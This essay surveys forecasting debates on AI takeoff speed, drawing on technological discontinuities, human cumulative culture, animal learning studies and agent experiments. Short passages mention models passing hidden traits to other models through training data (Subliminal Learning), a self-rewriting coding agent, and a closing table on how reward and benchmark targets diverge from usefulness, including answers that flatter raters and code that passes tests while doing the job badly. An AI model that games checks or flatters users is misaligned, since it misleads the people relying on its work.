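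Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while measures closer to what the product was for averaged 0.3. The German Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 42 kilometres up, 227 years ahead of the trend, but it was inaccurate, its shells carried little explosive, and it served mainly to frighten Parisians. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoothest in whatever people are optimizing for. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in image recognition up to 2012, had no jumps of more than ten years, though the image-recognition record covered only two years of earlier progress.

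Because the group searched for jumps, it calls its figures a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. It also relied on patchy records and on its own judgement about which trends were clear. Grace expected more checking to correct many details, but would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a digest of a 2021 debate, reports that the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by surveying technologies without selecting for jumps. He put the rate of jumps at 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the right starting figure for AI could be as low as 5%.

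Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that any such rate was useful. He argued that the power of the first atomic bomb followed from nuclear physics, regardless of the history of telescopes and steam engines, and he expects the power of the first general AI to follow from how intelligence works. Shah replied that nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics, which gave people a reason to expect a jump beforehand, and that he knew of no comparable fact about AI. The main candidate is the hominid variation argument, so the weight a forecaster should give the historical rate depends partly on how far they trust the comparison with evolution.

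### Poor first versions and fast improvement

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, looked for patterns in much of the same history. The clearest was that the first version of a major technology is almost always close to useless. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took about a day to send a message the length of two tweets, and failed after three weeks. Korzekwa attributes this pattern to people sacrificing everything else when they race to reach a milestone. For example, designers of a bomber that has to cross an ocean will give up its ability to carry bombs to get enough range.

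Progress then tends to speed up. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than fifteen years after the invention of the laser in 1960. Of AI Impacts' 38 trends, fifteen changed pace sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a jump, so a jump is often a sign that faster progress will follow.

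Korzekwa found that the speed-up was a less reliable pattern than the poor first version. He gave computer hardware as an exception, because it improved smoothly through several changes of technology. He also found that experts usually disagreed about which methods would work until the breakthrough came, so disagreement among AI researchers is a poor guide to how close a breakthrough is. He thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of his patterns was mostly wrong.

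The atomic bomb is his clearest exception to the rule about first versions. Its makers needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, and had very little fissile material, so they solved most of the practical problems before their first test. He concludes that a government spending billions on AI might likewise produce a new ability whose first version was already dangerous to the whole world.

When Korzekwa posted *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* on a forum, a commenter objected that physics alone explained the atomic bomb's advantage over earlier weapons. Nuclear fission releases about a million times as much energy as the same weight of chemical explosive, so even Little Boy, the simple and inefficient Hiroshima bomb, outdid every conventional weapon. Korzekwa answered that lasers had at least as large a physical advantage over earlier lights, yet the first laser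 was not very useful, because its builders could cheaply try again. Little Boy's makers had a strong reason to get it right the first time, because it contained about a billion dollars' worth of uranium.

If he is right, the first version of a technology is likely to be poor when failed attempts cost little. The largest AI training runs are expensive, but developers test their ideas on small models first, so their position is more like that of the laser builders. The commenter also complained that anyone free to choose the measure and the period can make any history look smooth, even a sudden AI takeoff. That is a fair warning about loose appeals to history, though AI Impacts found 39 large jumps when it applied one rule to every trend.

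### AI as normal technology

Christiano thinks AI will follow the pattern of other technologies at extraordinary speed, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect something closer to the usual speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal, and reject the picture of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, according to a passage quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay.

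Their reason is that an invention has to pass through several stages before it changes an economy. Narayanan uses programming as an example in slides that share the essay's title. Researchers invent a method, the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals then start making simple apps with it, and later people adapt their habits, perhaps to software made for one person. There is a big gap between models and products, and a model's test scores do not show whether people will find it useful.

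On this view, a jump in what models can do does not necessarily cause a jump in their effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) calls it strange that interest in the original essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed people, because a single product update is weak evidence about where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, an impressive release would not have refuted the essay. The essay is therefore a forecast about adoption, and it leaves open whether AI's abilities will rise gradually.

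In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of the essay. Kapoor and Narayanan list his evidence as of May 2026 on their website, which shares the essay's title. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures are weaker support than they appear because Yudkowsky expects them too, since he thinks world output will stay on trend until an AI abruptly ends the world. They count mainly against people who thought the economy would have sped up by now.

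Thompson disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about AI's dangers. He thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because even its developers do not know in advance what risks will emerge. He thinks this could justify governments in keeping some systems off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such bans would not contain the technology, because rival states can match the leading models within months, and that governments would do better to strengthen society's defences.

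They concede, however, that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. An AI company that uses its models for its own research does not have to wait either. The delays they describe slow the wider economy, whereas most forecasts of a sudden takeoff are about what happens inside a few laboratories.

Kapoor and Narayanan have made a concession about long AI tasks. In May 2026 Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that Google had not published the code, and that toy operating systems are common student projects. But they still counted the experiment as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

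oliviahelens's 2026 response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual effects do not show that AI belongs with past technologies. This is a good objection. Electricity spread slowly partly because factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, and the motors could not help plan that work, as AI might. The subtitle of *Lab vs. Life* raises another doubt by asking what would follow if developers could not build general AI in an ivory tower. The slow spread of products will also slow the growth of AI's abilities if AI has to learn from use in the world, but not if laboratories can manage without that experience.

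### Rejecting evolution and expecting a sudden rise

Forecasters who class AI with technology can therefore disagree by decades about its speed. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might work, rejects the comparison with evolution and still expects a sudden takeoff. In 2021 he defined the comparison as three claims about how people will build artificial general intelligence:

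1. Engineers will write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner one, as evolution searched for the human brain.
2. The outer algorithm will do most of the design work. Automatic tuning of a few settings in a program that people wrote does not count.
3. The inner algorithm will be the general intelligence by itself, able to answer a question without the outer one running.

Byrnes doubts that people will build it this way. In his alternative, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write.

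| In AI | The comparison he rejects | His alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers writing and revising code | No counterpart | Evolution shaping the genome |
| The training code | Natural selection | The genome |
| A training run | Human evolution | One person's lifetime of learning |
| The trained model | The human brain | What an adult knows and how they think |

Today's language models fit the first and third claims fairly well, since training sets a model's internal numbers and developers mostly leave them fixed during use. The second is harder to judge because people design the network and choose its data. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future AI that keeps learning as it works, as people do.

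In his alternative, the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees corresponds to a small difference in code. A training run is like one lifetime, and people become competent at most things within a couple of decades, so engineers would not have to repeat millions of years of evolution. A jump in capability therefore remains possible even without the evolution comparison.

In two 2025 posts titled "Foom & Doom", Byrnes explains why he expects an abrupt rise to superhuman AI, which is what the slang term "foom" means. He believes the brain relies on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet worked out, that language models do not use it, and that it would need far less computing power than they do. Language models learn largely by imitating human writing, so they pick up ideas people have already worked out and become useful long before they could have found those ideas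 alone.

A system that did not imitate people would have to work everything out for itself. It would look unimpressive until it could do that, and by then it would be most of the way to outperforming people. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research.

If he is right, Christiano's slightly worse version will exist, but hardly anyone will want it. Investors won't pay to enlarge it, and economies won't speed up before the powerful version arrives. His forecast follows from his claim that weak versions are useless, and he could hold it whether he compared AI development to evolution or to engineered technology.

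The claim is about a method that nobody has built, and it requires language models to stall before they reach general intelligence. Developers now train those models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, as well as by imitation, which blurs the line he draws. If the models keep improving, AI would already be very capable when his new method arrived, so the method would cause a smaller jump.

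## The case for human culture as a third comparison

Human brains reached their modern size long before anyone built an aircraft, which suggests that changes in the brain explain only part of what people can do. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, the behavioural scientist Michael Muthukrishna and the evolutionary biologist Kevin Laland argue that shared knowledge, more than individual brainpower, separates humans from other apes. Their view gives forecasters a third comparison for AI. It also weakens the comparison with evolution, because the sudden rise of humans may be due to culture rather than a small change in the brain's design.

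### Knowledge that builds on itself

Biologists call a behaviour cultural if animals learn it from others of their species and it lasts in the group. Many species have culture in this sense. Cumulative culture is knowledge that each generation passes on and improves. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) compares the process to a ratchet, which turns forward but does not slip back. Under the strictest definition, culture is cumulative only if it produces something that no one could have invented alone.

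Henrich illustrates the idea with lost explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the interior of Australia while eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely because they knew how to prepare it. The explorers had the same kind of brain but had not learned the method.

People can also improve a technique without knowing why it works. In laboratory studies, researchers ask a chain of volunteers to make paper aeroplanes, baskets or stone tools, each learning from the person before. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024), a review of this work, reports that the products can improve along the chain even when nobody understands why, as long as people copy the versions that succeed. Teaching, language, and larger or partly connected groups also help.

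### Toddlers against apes

If culture makes the difference, young children should already be much better than apes at learning from others, but not yet much better at dealing with the physical world. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each participant spent three to five hours on sixteen tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and following a person's gaze. Scores were the share of correct responses.

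| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children's brains were already much larger than a chimpanzee's, so equal scores on the physical tasks are hard to explain if humans simply have more general intelligence. But a toddler's brain is still developing, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so some general advantage might appear later in childhood even without much help from culture.

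Herrmann and colleagues offer another explanation for their results. The children beat the apes on the three causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool, so humans may be better at reasoning about hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons. The monkeys' scores were largely comparable to those of apes, which have much larger brains. If the tests cannot separate monkeys from apes, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is weaker evidence that their general abilities are equal.

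Other critics doubt the theory itself. Holekamp and Miikkulainen find it of limited use because they think it should explain general intelligence in every species that has it. Whiten (2017), in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, points out the paradox that social learning might be expected to reduce the value of thinking for oneself, since an animal that can copy an answer has less need to work it out. These objections mostly concern why large brains evolved. They leave room for the narrower claim that matters for AI, which is that an adult human owes most practical abilities to other people.

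### Culture in chimpanzees and bumblebees

Many researchers long thought that only humans could learn from others what they could not have invented on their own. Two studies from March 2024 found this ability in other animals.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in two groups a puzzle box and everything they needed to open it. None opened it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned from these two. The University of St Andrews' *Do as I do* (2024) describes a rival theory, that ape traditions arise because several individuals invent the same behaviour separately. The box is a counterexample, because the chimpanzees had ample time to invent the solution and did not.

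The bee experiment is stricter in one respect. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push aside a blue tab, for no reward, before it could push a red one to reach sugar. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours, and no bee opened one. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily hiding a reward under the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence by foraging beside a demonstrator for at most 13 hours, without receiving a reward for the first step.

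Neither the bee experiment nor the chimpanzee experiment shows animals building on what they learned. The five bees that succeeded had all watched demonstrators squeeze past both tabs in one movement, while the five whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately all failed, so learning seems to have depended on the demonstrator's technique. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, van Leeuwen cautions that this is only one study and that humans are far more inclined to copy one another.

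Some wild animals may have cumulative culture. A young Japanese macaque named Imo began washing sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953, and within a decade the monkeys were dipping them in the sea between bites. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025) describes bighorn sheep that people moved to new ranges. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over generations they travelled further and got better at finding high pastures. The same review reports that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stones for over 4,000 years, though keeping a technique that long is not evidence that improvements accumulated.

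Biologists still disagree about how to classify such cases, as *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science* (2026) recounts. According to *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways* (2025), humans differ from their relatives mainly in how accurately they copy and how often they invent and spread new behaviour. On this view, a difference of degree, not a wholly new ability, had very large effects.

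### How much accurate copying matters

A simple calculation shows how a difference of degree could do this. Suppose one person knows a skill and passes it to one learner, who passes it to another, and each copy succeeds with probability *p*. The first person certainly has the skill, the next has it with probability *p*, the one after with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of people in the chain is

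1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *p*)

Raising the accuracy with which people copy a skill from 50% to 55% lengthens the average chain of people it passes through from 2 to 2.2. Raising it from 90% to 95% lengthens the chain from 10 to 20. A skill that lasts twice as long gives people twice as long to improve it or combine it with something else.

But human copying is rarely that good. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, note that even 90% accuracy is uncommon in people, and that any skill learners can get from only one teacher must eventually die out unless something else sustains it. Real cultures survive because learners have several teachers. If each learner tries to learn from *n* different teachers, a skill lasts when *p* × *n* is greater than one. This is the same kind of threshold as in Yudkowsky and Soares's reactor, with learners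 in place of neutrons.

With two teachers, the skill disappears if each attempt succeeds half the time or less. Above that threshold, the share of the population that ends up with the skill rises steeply but continuously, reaching about a third at a 55% success rate and more than half at 60%.

In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated a whole culture rather than one skill. Each group started with two of ten possible basic skills. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invented a basic skill, combined two skills it had, modified one, or lost one. Lewis and Laland varied how often each event occurred and used the loss rate to represent copying accuracy, since groups that copy badly lose skills more often.

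In Lewis and Laland's model, cumulative culture appeared only when losses made up half of the events or fewer, and it grew much richer when they fell from 50% to 40%. That threshold follows almost directly from the set-up. Each event adds or removes one skill, so a group with 50% losses gains about as many skills as it loses, while one with 40% losses gains up to 1,000 skills over the run. The ranking of causes is more informative than the threshold. On its own, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in how rich the cultures became, the rate of combining skills explained 30%, and the rate of inventing new ones had no significant effect. Loss still mattered most when Lewis and Laland varied the four rates independently.

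Their model shows that a modest improvement in copying could have set off the human rise, but they had no measurements of how accurately different species copy, so they could not show that it did. Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, also argue that, because conditions vary, exact imitation may be less robust than watching others and then practising by trial and error.

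Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues found in the simulations for *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) that whether a species develops cumulative culture also depends on how it learns at the start. Species that already relied on social learning developed cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate, while species that began by learning individually needed nearly perfect copying. An animal that copies badly does worse than one that learns on its own, so selection tends not to favor the early stages of social learning. That would help explain why so few species, and perhaps only one, have developed cumulative culture.

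### Pope's estimate of the hidden reserve

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses culture to explain the human leap and then to dismiss it as a guide to AI. He gives a deliberately low estimate of how much learning is lost when an animal dies. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

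Natural selection makes roughly one update per generation. If people pass on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture keeps about 126,000 updates per generation, so Pope concludes that it advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Once ancestral humans could pass on enough knowledge to be useful, they gained access to a huge amount of learning that every earlier species had lost.

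The estimate treats a change in one brain and a genetic change across a species as equal units, and nobody can check whether they are. Its general conclusion would still hold if the estimate were far off, because genetic change would be as fast as cultural change only if people passed on less than about a billionth of what they learn.

The archaeological record is a harder problem. According to Lewis and Laland, hand axes appeared by 1.8 million years ago, and the next major way of making stone tools began about 200,000 years ago. A culture running 100,000 times faster than genes would hardly have taken so long. Early humans must have kept far less than one ten-thousandth of what they learned, or lacked some of the skills for sharing it. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that *Homo erectus* did not yet have the crucial social abilities. The reserve was therefore probably released slowly at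 first and then faster and faster.

Pope argues that AI training has no such reserve, because developers put much of their computing power into one large model rather than millions of small ones that they then delete. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, so tuning on small models can take little computation. Pope doubted that OpenAI used even as much computation to tune GPT-4 as it did in the final training run. Epoch AI has since estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final runs, which goes against his guess. But his argument depends only on the ratio of tuning to final training being nowhere near a billion to one.

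Developers still train most new models from scratch. Pope argues that reusing earlier training would gain them little, because each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If each generation used ten times as much as the last, all the earlier generations together would add up to 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11% of the newest one's computation.

He thinks a fast takeoff is still possible, because AI could improve quickly by contributing to AI research or by gathering its own training data, for instance by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. But he expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human case, since neither would produce a learner many thousands of times faster than anything before it. He also expects AI to gain abilities as it gets new data, rather than all at once through a jump in generality.

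### The published response

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest on views about AI run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) objected that almost no historical comparison would meet Pope's standard, since no two cases have quite the same mechanism. He also argued that if human civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress to develop, forecasters would surely expect slower progress from AI, so the speed at which it did develop must be some evidence about AI progress.

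Pope replied that the human leap is evidence that learning systems tend to leap only if it would have been less likely without such a tendency. He thinks it was almost certain either way, and so is no evidence of one, because any species that could pass on what its members learned, instead of losing it when they died, would have advanced rapidly.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to some general tendency that would have guaranteed the human leap. If culture alone had an 80% chance of producing the leap, seeing it happen raises the 20% only to about 24%. If culture alone had a 10% chance, the figure rises to about 71%. Mowshowitz accepts that the leap would provide no new evidence if its cause had made it inevitable, but he does not think the cause is that well understood. The doubts about the toddler tests and the long pause in stone tools support him on this point. Pope is right that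 the comparison becomes weaker evidence as the cultural explanation gets stronger, but it remains some evidence.

Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's two routes to rapid progress closely resemble culture. AI systems that improve AI research are like people working out how to teach other people, and AI systems that seek out data are like people preparing lessons for their children. Even if AI took over research one role at a time, he would expect the change to take a few years at most. He considers that abrupt enough, given that industrial civilisation has lasted centuries and farming millennia.

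### The same facts as a case for a fast takeoff

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo (2020) draws nearly the opposite lesson from culture. His argument relies on an overhang, an unused stock of resources or ability that can suddenly be put to use once a missing piece is found. Apes were already capable learners, and the missing piece was the ability to learn well from each other.

The chain calculation explains why the release might be fast. Better memory, attention and understanding of others all reduce copying errors, and each reduction helps more than the last. Culture could therefore be nearly useless to a species for a long time and then become valuable after a little more improvement in these abilities. If AI abilities depend on each other in this way, a skill that adds little to today's systems might add a great deal to slightly better ones. Ngo also asks whether apes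 lacked only a simple change. The answer depends on what evolution was selecting for.

Pope and Ngo agree that individual humans were already learning a lot, most of which went unused until culture developed. They disagree about whether the same is true of AI. For it to be true, AI systems would already have to be learning a lot, and some barrier would have to keep most of that learning from being used.

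Copying a finished model involves no such barrier because developers can duplicate its parameters exactly, so *p* equals 1 and the chain never breaks. Human teaching is far less exact, and in this respect AI is past the thresholds in the simulations. But exact copies add no new knowledge, and developers have no reliable way to merge what two copies learn separately.

Training a model on another model's outputs is closer to teaching. In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope describes how this could raise ability over several generations. A model produces many answers, a checker picks the good ones, and the developer trains the next model on those. The process works as long as the checker can distinguish better answers from worse ones. It can go very far in chess, where the rules decide who won, and in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. Pope expects it to stall in most practical fields,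 because nobody has a quick and reliable test of which scientific theory or military strategy is better.

Agents that share notes are the most likely source of an overhang. Most language models do not change while people use them, so what an agent works out during a task is lost afterwards unless someone saves it. Animal generations lose what they learn in much the same way in Pope's account, and his argument about training does not cover this loss.

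The size of the gain depends on how much of the lost learning is new. A million agents that each work for an hour a day would accumulate 114 years of experience daily. If one ten-thousandth of that is new and worth keeping, the fraction Pope gives for humans, the gain is 100 hours a day, or about what a dozen full-time workers experience. If the fraction is one hundredth, the gain is 10,000 hours a day. Developers already save some of this learning by training on records of past tasks and giving agents files to store notes in, which makes a gradual gain more likely than a sudden one.

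### Experiments with AI agents

Simple programs can already improve on the results of earlier ones. In *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024), simulated travellers found better routes over successive generations as newcomers joined experienced ones. They needed a clear goal, a memory and some way to pass information to newcomers, but no sophisticated communication or thought. Pairs of real pigeons also find better routes when researchers keep replacing one member, but Bridges and colleagues note that a pigeon could in theory have found the final route alone.

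In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained successive generations of agents by trial and error and let each generation watch the one before. These agents outperformed others that had the same total experience in one long lifetime, provided they balanced copying with exploring for themselves. As in human culture, though on a small scale, passing on knowledge achieved something that extra practice did not.

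Results with language models depend heavily on which model is used. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had groups of agents play a game in which they could give each other resources. The most successful half of each generation survived into the next, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Groups built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more generous and much richer over ten generations, while groups built on GPT-4o did not.

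Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied groups of 24 to 200 LLM agents. Randomly paired agents each picked a name from a list and earned points if their choices matched. Whole groups settled on one name, although no agent knew it belonged to a group. The shared name is a tradition, but the game gave the agents nothing to improve.

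A model that teaches another can also pass on more than the developer intends. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect appeared only when both models had started out the same or nearly the same. Copying between related models is unusually complete and includes traits that nobody can see in the training data.

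The clearest example of accumulation is in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025). They let a coding agent rewrite its own program, kept an archive of the variants, and let later variants build on any of them. After 80 rounds, the share of problems the agent solved on a standard software test had risen from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from better tools and working methods, much as human abilities grew with little change in the brain. This is only limited evidence of an overhang, because the best agent was about level with the best hand-designed open-source agents. The gains had mainly brought it up to the level of existing human engineering.

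### Culture on the five criteria

The clearest difference between culture and genetic evolution is that culture improves itself. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) describes how people learned to copy better by simplifying techniques, finding general principles and teaching more deliberately. In many hunter-gatherer societies, children mostly learn by watching adults, who may slow down for them. Many herding societies instruct children more explicitly, and industrial states made school compulsory. Each improvement in teaching made the next easier to preserve, long before organised science did the same for research.

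| Criterion | Human culture |
|---|---|
| What the process optimizes for | People favour what seems useful and copy the successful, though harmful customs also survive. |
| How many developers compete | Many groups invent at once and borrow from each other, so a lead rarely lasts. |
| How fast feedback arrives | It often comes within a day or a season, but the benefits of some customs are too slow or hidden for anyone to notice. |
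| Whether intermediate systems can be observed | Neighbours can see and use each improvement, though a rival species could watch without being able to copy it. |
| Whether the process improves itself | Language, teaching, writing and schools all speed up later learning. |

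## What the process is optimizing for

Culture may explain how humans pulled so far ahead of other apes, but it doesn't explain why no other animal developed language and teaching earlier. Christiano addressed this in his February 2018 reply to the hominid variation argument. He thinks simple changes could have made apes much better at sharing knowledge or designing technology, and that these changes came late because natural selection had not been favouring those abilities. But AI developers want useful systems from the start. According to Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument*, Ngo gave this reply its name in 2020.

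### The argument in steps

A process can optimize for something without having a goal. It only needs to keep the variants that do better on some measure and discard the rest. For natural selection, the measure is how many descendants an animal leaves. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever helped individual animals leave descendants. For most of the history of apes, that did not include skill at technology, science or building up culture.
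2. A process tends to improve gradually on the measure it optimizes, while other measures can change abruptly.
3. AI developers will optimize for usefulness throughout.
4. So AI's usefulness will probably rise smoothly, even though human power did not.

Christiano gives two reasons for the premise about natural selection. First, a skill that would help an animal's distant descendants spreads only if it also helps the animal now. Second, selection acts mainly on individuals, but the benefits of human intelligence go mostly to groups. Someone who passes on knowledge to the next generation gains little from doing so. As animals and their surroundings change, the value of a skill can change quickly, so selection can go from not favouring the skill to favouring it strongly. Christiano accepts that something similar often happens within a single AI training run, but he doesn't expect it across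 the whole research community.

The argument also limits how much anyone can learn from the human leap. Suppose there is a 50% chance that selection changed in this way, and that such a change would have caused the leap. The leap then had at least a 50% chance of happening even if intelligence had no special tendency to jump, so observing it can at most double the odds of such a tendency. If the chance is only 10%, the odds could rise up to tenfold. Yudkowsky replies that theories that explain away the few awkward facts often deserve little confidence to begin with.

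It is hard to say how much weight Christiano's argument deserves, because he doesn't say when selection changed. Hominid brains grew over millions of years, which suggests that selection for some kind of intelligence was long and fairly steady. He could still be right, because brains could have grown to handle social rivalry long before selection favoured accurate teaching.

### Why other animals lack advanced culture

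In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo examined the argument by asking whether simple changes to chimpanzees would make them much better at accumulating culture. He put the chance at 50%. In a later comment, he defined "simple" changes as those that about 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for early forms of culture could produce. He then estimated how likely each of three explanations was to be the most important reason other animals have nothing like human language, imitation and teaching.

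| Explanation | Ngo's estimate | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced culture is not very useful to animals without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Some abilities may become valuable suddenly, once others are good enough |
| Advanced culture would be useful, but selection does not directly favour it | 45% | The human leap says little about AI, as Christiano argues |
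| Advanced culture is too complex for animals without those skills to acquire | 15% | Developers may add some abilities quickly once the groundwork exists |

The case for the 45% explanation is that culture takes more than one participant. An animal born with a gift for language would have nobody to talk to. Even if others could understand it, they would need a reason to believe it, and it would need to get something in return. Ngo doubts that these obstacles were decisive, because chimpanzees and other animals help one another, and helping faces the same problem. Helping probably began among relatives, and Laland has suggested that language did too. Ngo still rates this explanation highest, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strict breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

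The case for the 40% explanation rests partly on the chain calculation, in which copying becomes much more valuable as errors become rare. Ngo adds anthropologist Robin Dunbar's theory that human brains grew to cope with larger social groups. Culture is probably more useful in a larger group because each animal has more companions to learn from.

These two explanations are hard to separate. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, animals that copy badly do worse than animals that learn alone. If the same is true of real animals, selection did not favour culture because a little of it was useless. Developers could face the same problem with an ability that adds nothing until it works well, but unlike natural selection, they can decide to fund it through the useless stage.

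Rohin Shah objected to treating the lack of culture as an oversight by evolution. He gave the analogy of a physicist who, after years of studying physics, needs abstract algebra for a research problem and learns it much faster than a beginner would. The physicist's ability at algebra jumps, but their earlier learning wasn't strange, because its aim was physics.

Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which a breeder starts with monkeys and always chooses the ones that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought their progress would be much smoother than human progress had been, at least if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt. Nobody can run the experiment, so this part of the dispute rests on intuition.

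Differences among people raise a similar question. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain was about average in size, but he was far better at inventing things than the average person. Christiano thinks his argument also covers this case, though less well, because selection came closer to favouring technical skill in humans than in chimpanzees.

### Why removing the human case is not enough

Even if a change in selection fully explained the human leap, that would only remove a reason to expect a jump, not give evidence that progress is smooth. Smooth progress is a specific prediction, and it could be wrong even if evolution tells us nothing about AI. In the transcript of their 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky complains that Christiano sets the human case aside and then returns to smooth progress as if it needed no defence. A better argument would start from how ability rose with investment during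 human evolution and show how that relationship changes when engineers replace natural selection.

Christiano offers part of a mechanism. If the ability to learn anything is very valuable, designers will give up speed and low cost to get it, so it should first appear in weak, inefficient systems. Yudkowsky finds this very plausible but doesn't think it leads to a slow rise. A developer could give such a system a hundred times as much computing power, and nothing in Christiano's argument shows that it would take several more years to become dangerous. The system might also have skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code.

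Christiano also guessed in 2021 that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, would quickly reach some level of revenue below $10 million a year and then double every year. Starting from $10 million in 2021, that gives $160 million in 2025. In November 2025 the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor each reached revenue of $1 billion a year, together more than twelve times that amount. This put them almost four years ahead of his curve, which is less than the ten years that AI Impacts would count as a substantial discontinuity.

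Yudkowsky's view did no better on this test. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He also warned that competition can keep a company's earnings well below the value of its product. His demand for a specific curve is reasonable, but he gave none for the years before a takeoff, so steady growth in those years is not evidence against his view.

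### What AI developers optimize

Companies want useful AI, but no training procedure optimizes for usefulness directly. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. They then train it to give answers that people rate highly, and increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or a program that has to pass tests. Developers compare the models on benchmarks, and customers decide which ones to pay for.

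| Target | How it can differ from usefulness |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Some text is easy to predict but unimportant, and the best answer may not be the likeliest one |
| Ratings from people | People may prefer an answer that flatters them or sounds confident |
| Tasks a computer can check | A program can pass its tests and still do the job badly, and many valuable tasks have no automatic check |
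| Benchmark scores | Developers can improve the score without improving the work it is meant to represent |
| Revenue | Customers may not notice an ability, and laws may stop companies from selling it |

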